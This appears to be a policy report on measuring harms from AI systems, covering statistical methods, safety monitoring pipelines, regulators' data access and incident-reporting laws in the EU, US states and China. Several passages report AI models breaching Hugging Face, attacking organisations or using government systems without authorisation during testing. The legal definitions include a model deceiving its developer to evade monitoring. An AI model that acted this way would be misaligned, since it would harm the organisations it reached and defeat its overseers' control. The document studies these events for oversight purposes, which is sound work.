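It is similarly hard to tell whether investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic AI-generated video, images or voices) are getting worse. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI's report had no section on AI before that year, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Most victims never complain, and research from before the current wave of AI put the share who complain to an official or consumer body at 4.8%.

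The number of American adults who use the internet, 249 million, is easy to find but is a poor substitute for the missing exposure figure, because it has barely changed since 2023. If scammers sent three times as many fake videos and fooled twice as many people, the rate per internet user would double, even though each video fooled fewer people on average. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts have probably grown faster than losses, but they won't classify the trend based on a guess.

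### Phases instead of rates

Public health agencies often have to act before they know how many people are ill. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they described the situation in phases, such as acceleration and decline, and matched their measures to the phase. Abraham and colleagues propose the same for AI harms, with six phases:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion, with no effective controls
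- endemic and unmitigated, meaning persistently common
- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

Their procedure first corrects the incident counts for the delay between an event and its report. It then adjusts for exposure and for public attention, using Google search data where attention distorts the counts. Statistical software checks the adjusted counts for lasting shifts, and simple rules assign a phase based on the level and the trend.

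They tested this on self-driving cars in California, where companies must report every collision during testing within ten days. If the method worked, phases calculated from the AI Incident Database should have resembled those calculated from these compulsory reports. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, but the compulsory reports never produced the phase "no evidenced occurrence".

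Abraham and colleagues conclude that software cannot determine phases from news-based records alone, and that panels of experts should do it with the software's help. To demonstrate, they read the incident reports themselves and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. This is a sensible way to read the records, but a weak test of the method, because Abraham and colleagues already had the compulsory data, no separate panel took part, and the turning points reflect how many cars were on the road rather than how safe each car was.

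There are no compulsory reports of deepfake incidents to check the counts against. As a substitute for exposure, Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted level of incidents jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the 43 months to September 2025. The jump remained under every reasonable change to the settings. Under the six-phase rules, the new level counted as "endemic and mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any outside measure had reduced the problem structurally.

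That label is consistent with the "unclassifiable" verdict on deepfake scams, because the phase describes the level of harm, while the trajectory describes the change in exposure and rate. A harm can remain common for years while nobody knows whether the average attempt is becoming more or less successful. GitHub popularity is also a poor measure of how many people scammers contact, since one copy of a program can produce thousands of videos.

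Labels like these can spread quickly. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues report that a Guardian headline described the post as a "study" four days later.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug safety agencies have long had to count reports of harm without knowing how many people took the drug. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a veterinary commentary, illustrates the problem with two human painkillers. In 2024 there were 727 reports of adverse reactions to paracetamol and ten to meloxicam. This is probably because far more people take paracetamol, rather than because it is 72 times as dangerous.

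The proportional reporting ratio gets around the missing total by asking whether one kind of harm takes up an unusually large share of a product's reports. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, worked with the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions. The formula is:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here *a* is the number of reports of the harm for the product, and *b* is the number of other reports about that product. For all other products, *c* is the number of reports of the same harm, and *d* is the number of other reports.

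Imagine a national complaints office for chatbots. It has 200 reports about one chatbot, 30 of which concern self-harm, and 1,800 reports about all the others, 90 of which do. Self-harm makes up 15% of the reports about the first chatbot and 5% of the rest, so the ratio is 3. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. It also passes the thresholds in *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs*: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a score of at least 4 on the chi-squared test, a standard check for chance. (Here the score is about 32.)

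The main weakness is that unrelated reports can move the ratio. Suppose the company mishandles a price change and 400 of the same chatbot's users complain about their bills. Self-harm now makes up 30 of 600 reports, or 5%, so the ratio drops to 1 and the warning disappears, even though the chatbot is as dangerous as before. News coverage can raise the ratio if it prompts people to report one kind of harm and not others.

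For this reason, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* stresses that such ratios cannot estimate risk or establish a cause. They can only suggest what to investigate, and even then they need care when an agency checks many products at once. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, note that the ratio treats each pair of drug and reaction separately, which can produce too many false alarms. An office that compared 50 chatbots on 20 kinds of harm would calculate 1,000 ratios, and some would look alarming by chance.

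### Estimating what nobody recorded

Two incomplete lists of the same kind of event can reveal roughly how many events are on neither. The technique, capture-recapture, began with counting fish. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, and later checks what fraction of a new catch carries a mark. For lists, the formula is:

estimated total = (cases on list 1 × cases on list 2) ÷ cases on both lists

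Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland (2022), in *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, applied it to deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 on both lists. The inspectorate had therefore caught 98 of the register's 141 deaths, or about 70%. If it caught the same share of all deaths, its 171 were 70% of the total:

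171 × 141 ÷ 98 = 246

The two lists together recorded 214 different deaths, and the formula implied that another 32 were missing from both. Gjertsen and colleagues then searched two registers of compensation claims and found exactly 32 more.

The exact match was partly luck. Pairing the inspectorate's records with one of the compensation registers gave an estimate of 265, and the true total may have been above 246, because some deaths may have been missing from all four registers. Still, both estimates were much closer to the true total than the inspectorate's own count of 171.

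The Norwegian registers had a great advantage because a personal identification number showed which records belonged to the same person. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* lists reliable matching as one of four conditions for the method. The other three are that the population is clearly defined, every case has the same chance of appearing on a given list, and the lists are independent of each other.

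Independence is the condition most likely to fail for AI incidents. In the invented pharmacy case, suppose that the poison helpline knew of eight of the ten recorded overdoses, the hospitals knew of five, and three were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 13, so about three overdoses went unrecorded. But if the helpline sends the worst cases to hospital, the overlap is larger than it would be by chance, and the estimate is too low. If parents who go straight to hospital don't call the helpline, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because no one can tell from two lists alone whether they depend on each other.

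The two large AI incident databases would be a particularly bad pair because both rely mainly on the news. For 2025, the AI Incident Database had six individual self-harm cases and the OECD's monitor had three. If all three were among the six, the formula would give 6 × 3 ÷ 3 = 6, implying that no cases were missing. But six would be an estimate of how many cases reach the press, not of how many occur. A hospital register and a chatbot company's own records would be a better pair, if anyone could match the patients to the users.

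Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on incomplete records of AI agents' actions for which the true total was known, and found that it could produce badly wrong estimates that looked normal.

### Choosing a number for a decision

Total harm is exposure multiplied by the harm rate, so it falls only if the rate drops by a larger factor than exposure grows. Chatbot conversations about self-harm tripled, so the failure rate would have had to drop from 60% to 20% to keep the number of harmful ones at 2.4 million. By the estimate above, it dropped only to 33%. For self-driving cars, holding crashes at 537 would have required a rate of 2.9 per million miles instead of 5.4.

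Even a clear fall in the rate does not prove that a particular safeguard caused it. Health services need the total for their planning, and they should prefer monthly figures because these show a turning point. A city deciding whether to allow more self-driving cars also needs to know how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same journeys, because total crashes could fall even as self-driving crashes rise.

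The data often will not support any of these figures. A regulator that has complaints but no user numbers can still use reporting ratios to decide which product to examine first, but it should not publish them as a safety ranking. If two independently compiled lists of cases barely overlap, most cases are probably on neither, and better reporting is likely to help more than further analysis of the existing records. A phase label can help a government choose between watching a harm and acting on it, provided the experts who assign it explain their reasons.

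A lack of exposure data limits most of this work. The companies that run AI systems usually know how many people use them and for how long, but outsiders mostly have to estimate this from occasional announcements.

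## Who holds the evidence, and how can outsiders get it?

The companies that build and run AI systems hold most of the evidence about the harm those systems do. In the invented pharmacy case, for example, only the chain could look up the 20,000 conversations about children's doses. Outsiders can get some of this evidence through laws, agreements and their own research, but each route covers only part.

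### What developers can see

Sidhu and colleagues describe how large AI providers check conversations in several layers. Fast automated classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) screen what the user types and what the model writes. Slower programs, which use more computing power, re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged. Other programs periodically search the accumulated logs for problems that the live screening cannot detect.

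One layer of monitoring isn't enough because most of its alarms could be false. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, or 1,500 in every million. Suppose a fast classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,350 people and wrongly flag 9,985, so almost nine alarms in ten would be false. If a slower check then kept 95% of the true alarms and dismissed 95% of the false ones, human reviewers would have about 1,280 true alarms and 500 false ones to look at. Together, the two checks would miss roughly 220 of the 1,500. A more sensitive classifier would miss fewer but give the reviewers more to read, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that this balance may get harder to keep as systems grow.

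Developers also receive complaints from users, and they know how many people use a product, how often and in which countries.

Even so, automated monitors miss many incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. It found that people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. This was partly because nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Engineers had also adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of software, where the usual signs of trouble are failed requests and slow responses. Bad answers from a model look different, and users were often the ones who noticed them. The monitors' alarms were also false 11.0% of the time, compared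 with 3.8% in the other services.

Most of these incidents were faults in a service rather than injuries to anyone. Of the serious ones that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, about half involved degraded performance, over a third involved failed deployments, and 14.5% involved invalid output from the model. The 38.3% therefore doesn't measure the share of harms to people that monitors miss. That share is probably higher, because a program can detect an unresponsive server much more easily than a plausible but wrong dose.

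Developers also lack some of the evidence. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that a developer doesn't know how people use its model inside another company's product unless that company monitors that use and reports it. The developer also rarely learns what happened after a conversation ended, so the pharmacy's AI company could have had every log and still not known that a child was in hospital.

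### Analysing conversations without exposing them

Conversation logs would reveal a great deal about the causes of harm, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs. Some developers have built tools that let a model do the reading and give staff only descriptions of large groups. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, works roughly as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
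2. Software groups the summaries that have similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The software discards groups with too few conversations or users.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

An analyst might then see "parents ask about painkiller doses for young children", with a total of 20,000, without opening any conversations. OpenAI took a related approach in its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*. Automated classifiers labelled a sample of messages by topic and purpose, and the researchers did not read the messages.

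These methods measure exposure well but are much worse at finding a rare harm. The ten conversations that led to overdoses in the pharmacy case looked like thousands of harmless ones, so the software would probably have grouped them all together. Even if it had separated the ten, a minimum group size of 50 would have removed them from the results. Clio's developers call this a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off", according to Rao and colleagues. They also caution that patterns in one AI system may not hold for another with different users and abilities.

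Outsiders who read such a study have to trust the company's categories and classifiers. The company could let an independent auditor run the classifiers on conversations with known labels and publish the error rates. The auditor wouldn't need to see any real user's messages.

### Which data each task needs

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) made an early case for governments to collect this information themselves. It argued that companies have little incentive to publish it and that civil society groups cannot get it. It mainly proposed connecting three kinds of information held by different parties: how businesses build models into products, how people use those products, and what happens as a result. For example, usage data could show that many employers screen job applicants with the same few AI systems.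 A biased system could lead many of them to reject the same people, and no single employer would know.

What a monitor needs depends on the task:

| Task | Data needed | In the pharmacy case | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a harm rate | usage totals and a count of harms | 20,000 conversations, ten overdoses | the chain; hospitals and the helpline |
| Find the cause | logs, instructions to the model, internal records | the chatbot never asked about strength | the chain, perhaps the AI company |
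| Test the system | access to the model as customers use it | new questions about both bottles | the chain and the AI company |
| Judge a fix | a dated record of every change | the new instructions in May | the chain and the AI company |

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments start by asking companies for a few basic figures, including the number of users, the amount of use by industry and region, the purposes of requests, and how often applications give a model tools such as a web browser. A company could supply all of these as totals, without sharing anyone's conversations.

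Testing may require more than the model itself. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

The record of changes is easy to neglect because nobody needs it until later. If the AI company had updated its model in May without telling anyone, the pharmacy chain might have credited its own fix with an improvement that came from the update.

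Large gaps remain. Rao and colleagues drew on workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described an "information asymmetry" between those who hold the data and those who need it. They couldn't tell what outside applications did with their data, and some were unsure where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. More than 400 people attended another NIST workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists evidence collection and information sharing as future work. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US administration's name for AI.)

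### What companies choose to publish

Companies can publish whatever they like about their own systems, and nobody has a right to ask for more. Voluntary disclosure has still revealed a good deal. Almost everything known about how many people discuss suicide with chatbots comes from figures OpenAI released. In July 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

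A company that discloses voluntarily can stop when candour becomes uncomfortable. Publishing its failure rate also gives journalists and opposing lawyers material to use against it, which a competitor can avoid by staying silent. Stein and colleagues note that voluntary cooperation depends on goodwill, so governments' information may be biased towards the most cooperative companies.

Regular data sharing might work better than occasional company announcements. Stein and colleagues point to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives regular aggregated data from payment companies. A 2017 law also lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. If chatbot companies supplied monthly usage totals in the same way, analysts would no longer have to estimate exposure from press statements and web traffic.

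### What the EU's AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can start by demanding documents and information. Under *Article 92* (European Commission), it can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole. A company that refuses access risks a fine.

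Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this access can include the source code, the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), the computers that host the model, and everything else the company's employees can reach. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of the evaluators' work. This presumably keeps the company from learning which tests to prepare for.

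The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must protect what they learn. The company can object to an expert if it gives reasons.

Users' conversations are not on the regulation's list of what access may include. To obtain them, or statistics based on them, the AI Office would probably have to use its separate power to demand information, which is the power it has used so far. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

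The Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's security breaches. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

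Stanciuc reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both breaches happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research, but legal experts had questioned whether the Act covers this. If the exemption applies, the Office will find it hard to get evidence about a company's most capable systems while they are still at the research stage.

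The Commission has used these powers to get some answers, but the public has not yet learned much as a result. The regulation protects business secrets, so the Office doesn't automatically share the evidence it receives.

The Office also has limited means of checking what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Office can verify some claims at little expense by hearing from people who already know the facts, and Mätzler notes that it has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for businesses that build products on someone else's model.

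### Vetted researchers and the Digital Services Act

The strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT in that tier as a search engine. The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so researchers had obtained nothing from ChatGPT under the DSA in 2026.

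*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains two rights that the DSA gives researchers. "Vetted" researchers can request data that is not public if their work helps to detect or understand risks to society, or to judge the company's measures against them. To be vetted, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show they can keep the data secure. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, can obtain whatever is publicly accessible on the service. On a social network this includes a huge number of posts, but ChatGPT has little comparable data because its conversations are private.

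Nobody has settled whether these rights extend to ordinary chat. OpenAI counted 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but they are only some of the people who use the chatbot there. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including chat, because the DSA requires a company to assess the risks of "related systems" as well as the service itself. However, the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which is a precedent for excluding chat.

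Whether the DSA covers chat matters a lot for research on self-harm. The DSA requires companies to assess risks to users' mental well-being, but someone in crisis is more likely to confide in the chatbot than to use it to search the web. If the rules don't cover chat, researchers could study how ChatGPT chooses its news sources but still have no right to data on the conversations that worry people most.

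AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is now using vetted access to study another AI product. It is investigating whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, draw readers away from news sites. Each lost click is trivial, so an incident database would be unlikely to record this harm. Data from Google could show whether the lost clicks add up to a serious loss.

### Testing institutes and independent researchers

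By 2024, the UK and US government testing institutes had voluntary agreements to test leading developers' models before release. The early agreements led to published findings, including a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024. Tests before release cannot show how often a model does harm in use, and Stein and colleagues suggested extending the agreements to cover data on what happens after release. Because the agreements are voluntary, developers can end them.

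Independent researchers can test a chatbot through an ordinary customer account, but a good test for harm looks like misuse. A researcher who poses as a suicidal teenager 500 times to see how often the chatbot responds badly may trigger automated screening and lose the account. They may also break terms of use that forbid attempts to get around the safeguards.

A safe harbour for research is a promise that good-faith work will not have these consequences. It needs to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because a researcher who is safe from the courts but locked out of the product cannot finish the study. In return, researchers could agree to leave other users' data alone and to warn the company about a dangerous flaw before publishing it. A company can write such a promise into its terms, but it can also take it out again, so a law would protect researchers more reliably. (A safe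 harbour for companies that report their own incidents is a separate idea.)

The benefit of a safe harbour is hard to measure because it consists of studies that people would otherwise have abandoned. A safe harbour also doesn't give anyone access to logs or usage totals. The researcher could use the 500 conversations to show that a chatbot fails one time in ten under test, but would still not know how many real teenagers had received a bad answer.

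### Surveys and public traces

Outsiders can collect some evidence without a company's permission. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and web-traffic services estimate how many people visit each chatbot. The self-harm estimate took its market shares from this kind of traffic data. Surveys can also cover effects that logs don't record, such as whether a teenager sees less of their friends. But people do not always know or admit what they use. Participants in NIST's workshops pointed out that employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts, so a survey of employers would miss some of that use.

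The UK's AI Security Institute studied public traces of AI agents by examining 177,000 agent tools, which are programs that let an agent do things such as browse the web or control a computer. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) draws on this study and reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of such tools by early 2026. Developers had designed half of the downloaded agents to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions. Many supported finance and business operations.

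A regulator could use such figures to decide where to look first, perhaps at agents that can move money. Like the GitHub figures for deepfake programs, they are a poor measure of exposure, because download counts are weak evidence of use. They also omit tools that companies build for themselves and never publish.

### Privacy, trade secrets, security and cost

Privacy is the most serious objection to giving outsiders more data, and removing names does not resolve it. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had aggregated or pseudonymised (names replaced with codes). Rao and colleagues give the example of an AI agent whose identifier reveals nothing about its user. Someone could still work out who the user is from the times and details of the agent's activities, which an incident report might list.

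Totals can also reveal private information about individuals. Suppose a researcher asks how many users in a small town discussed an HIV diagnosis with a chatbot and gets 12, then asks for the number excluding men over 70 and gets 11. The difference reveals that one man over 70 discussed the diagnosis, and his neighbours may be able to guess who he is.

A data holder can refuse to answer questions about small groups, or add a small random number to every answer. Answers of 12 and 11 might then become 10 and 13, and the difference would reveal nothing reliable about the man. The same adjustment would barely change a total of 12,000. But the most serious harms are often rare, so these protections do the most damage to the figures a monitor would want, and an aggregate safe enough to publish may be useless for finding ten overdoses.

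Researchers who need detailed data can analyze it in a secure research environment instead of receiving a copy. They log in and run their analysis there, and staff check the results before anything leaves the system. Access can also be tiered. The public might see monthly totals, vetted researchers might work in the secure environment on records without names, and only an investigator with legal authority would see the full logs of a particular case.

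Legal restrictions can still prevent a company from sharing its data. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that the company cannot legally share without consent, and that its contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing. Consent solves the first problem for users willing to give it. Stein and colleagues mention WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share. But people who know that researchers will read their conversations probably won't confide what they would tell a chatbot in private.

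Retention rules involve a similar compromise, because deleting a log protects it from hackers but also prevents the company from handing it over as evidence. One sensible arrangement would be to keep full conversations for a few months, keep monthly totals and the record of changes for years, and suspend deletion for any conversation that someone has linked to a harm. Full conversations need to be kept for those few months because many harms come to light late.

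Trade secrets are a weaker objection, at least for basic figures. Stein and colleagues accept that figures on usage by industry or region could show competitors where the gaps in the market are, but they suggest that publishing some of them might encourage useful competition. A government could publish the figures in broad bands, or a year late, and keep the exact numbers for its own analysts. Stein and colleagues also point out that promising complete secrecy to companies is risky, because in other industries it has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

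The security objection is that a detailed account of how someone misused a model may teach others to do it. This is a good reason to share the method only with people who can fix the weakness, but it hardly justifies withholding the number of cases or the kind of harm.

Someone also has to pay for this work. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, while independent monitors need funding as well as access. Costs vary greatly with the kind of data. A company that bills its customers already knows roughly how much they use the product, so a usage total costs little to report. A secure environment with staff who check every result is expensive, so it makes sense to build one only for questions that totals can't answer.

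### Models that run on users' own computers

All these ways of getting logs depend on a company having them. Several developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Stein and colleagues explain that the evidence then depends on where the model runs. If a cloud company hosts it, that company still processes the conversations. If the maker of an application runs it on rented servers, a regulator could still ask the businesses involved. But if a person runs the model on their own hardware, the questions and answers never have to leave the machine, and the developer may not know that the conversation took place.

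Monitoring these models matters more as they become more capable. Matias and Zhang cite June 2026 work by University of Toronto researchers showing that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Because developers cannot observe such incidents, Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should cover everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that host models and build products with them.

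Some monitoring is still possible without a central log. Download counts roughly indicate a model's popularity, and researchers can survey people about what they run at home. Developers can mark a model's output so others can recognise it later, although Rao and colleagues note that users can easily remove such marks from text. Banks, hospitals, websites and other affected organisations can record the harm that reaches them.

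Open-weight models are easier to test than closed ones, since anyone can examine the published weights for as long as they like without asking the developer. But users can also modify the model, so the version that passed the tests may not be the one that did the harm. If a later test uncovers a dangerous fault, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot replace the copies people already have.

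If the pharmacy chain had run such a model on its own servers, the chain would have had all the logs and the AI company none. If a parent had asked a model running on a laptop at home, the only record of the overdose outside the laptop might have been at the hospital, and staff there would have noted the use of AI only if they had asked where the dose came from.

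## Which incidents must be reported by law, and how fast?

Reporting laws require companies to tell regulators about incidents without being asked, so that regulators know when to demand evidence. The European Union, California and China already have such laws, and New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027. The US federal government has demanded reports without passing a law.

The reporting deadlines range from one hour to 15 days, but they apply only to events that meet the legal definition of a reportable incident. The American states' definition is so narrow that no known break-in by an AI agent has clearly met it, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

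### The rules side by side

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | developers of the most capable general-purpose models | providers of high-risk AI systems | frontier developers | frontier developers | generative AI services; network operators |
| To whom | the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | the authority in the country where the incident happened | the state's Office of Emergency Services | a state agency (in New York, the Department of Financial Services) | the responsible regulators |
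| Trigger | serious incident | serious incident | critical safety incident | critical safety incident | illegal content; larger cybersecurity incidents |
| Deadline | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | no fixed limit for content; 1 to 4 hours for most cybersecurity incidents |
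| Penalty | up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | up to $1 million per violation | in New York, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | set by existing internet and security laws |
| What the public sees | no routine publication | no routine publication | anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | in New York, a yearly report | no routine publication |
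| Start | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | August 2026 on paper, later in practice | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2023 (content); November 2025 (cybersecurity) |

These laws leave out a lot of ordinary harm. In the invented pharmacy case, the ten overdoses would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three American states. In China, a wrong dose is probably neither illegal content nor a cybersecurity incident. In the EU, the AI company might have to report the overdoses if they seriously damaged a child's health and its model was capable enough to fall under Article 55, but the company might not know about them.

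### Europe's two reporting duties

Article 55 covers the developers of general-purpose models that the Act considers powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". They must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The European Commission has published a form for these reports, which the law firm act legal describes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission states in the form that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

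According to Agent Liability EU, a website on the Act, the Act defines an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious damage to someone's health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds numbers. A developer that signs the Code promises a first report within:

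- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The 5-day category matters for break-ins by AI agents, because the Act's own list of consequences doesn't mention cybersecurity.

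Article 73 instead applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadlines in the table run from the day the provider became aware of the incident, so a slow investigation doesn't extend them. Taylor Wessing (2025), another law firm, notes that the provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later. After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

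The reporting duty in Article 73 will probably bind almost nobody until December 2027. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that put a system in that category are not yet in effect. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement applies to Chapter III of the Act, which determines which systems are high-risk and what their providers must do. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so its own start date, which the consulting firm RSM expected to be August 2026, did not move.

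Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins. Authorities can also restrict or withdraw a product. These reporting duties add to older ones, so a company may also have to notify a data protection authority if an incident exposes personal data.

### One definition in three American states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. An event has to fit one of four descriptions:

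- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The laws set the scale of such a risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to provoke doesn't count.

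Only the last one can apply before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena object that under a law with such a high bar, governments mostly receive reports of incidents they would learn about anyway. For example, a government would hear about an AI system killing 50 people even if no law required a report.

The reports can be very short, as they have to contain little more than the date, the reason the event qualifies and a brief description. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how the company detected the event, how long detection took, whether there were earlier warnings and when the company plans to resume testing.

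### What China requires

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Other accounts give the impression that China has no such mandate. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) recommend that Chinese regulators begin to require catastrophic-risk tests and written safety policies from frontier developers, which suggests that China's rules on such risks were still limited.

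China's 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Since November 2025, a separate regulation has required network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report these incidents, and most others have four.

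These are the fastest deadlines in the table, but neither rule was written for an AI agent that ignores its instructions. If an agent broke into a company's network in China, the reporting duty would fall most clearly on the company that runs the network, whether or not the agent's developer disclosed the break-in. If the agent did something harmful without causing a network incident or producing illegal content, there might be nobody who had to report it. China therefore requires some AI incidents to be reported, but has no equivalent of California's "critical safety incident" category.

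Zhang and Kodama argue that one could fit into existing institutions. China already divides emergency response into four phases, and the core of a frontier developer's safety policy corresponds to the prevention and monitoring phases.

### The American federal demand

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, that its models had used government and other systems without authorisation. The same day, the task force's leaders responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement. According to the article, the statement applies to all AI companies but does not make clear what would happen to one that failed to disclose an incident.

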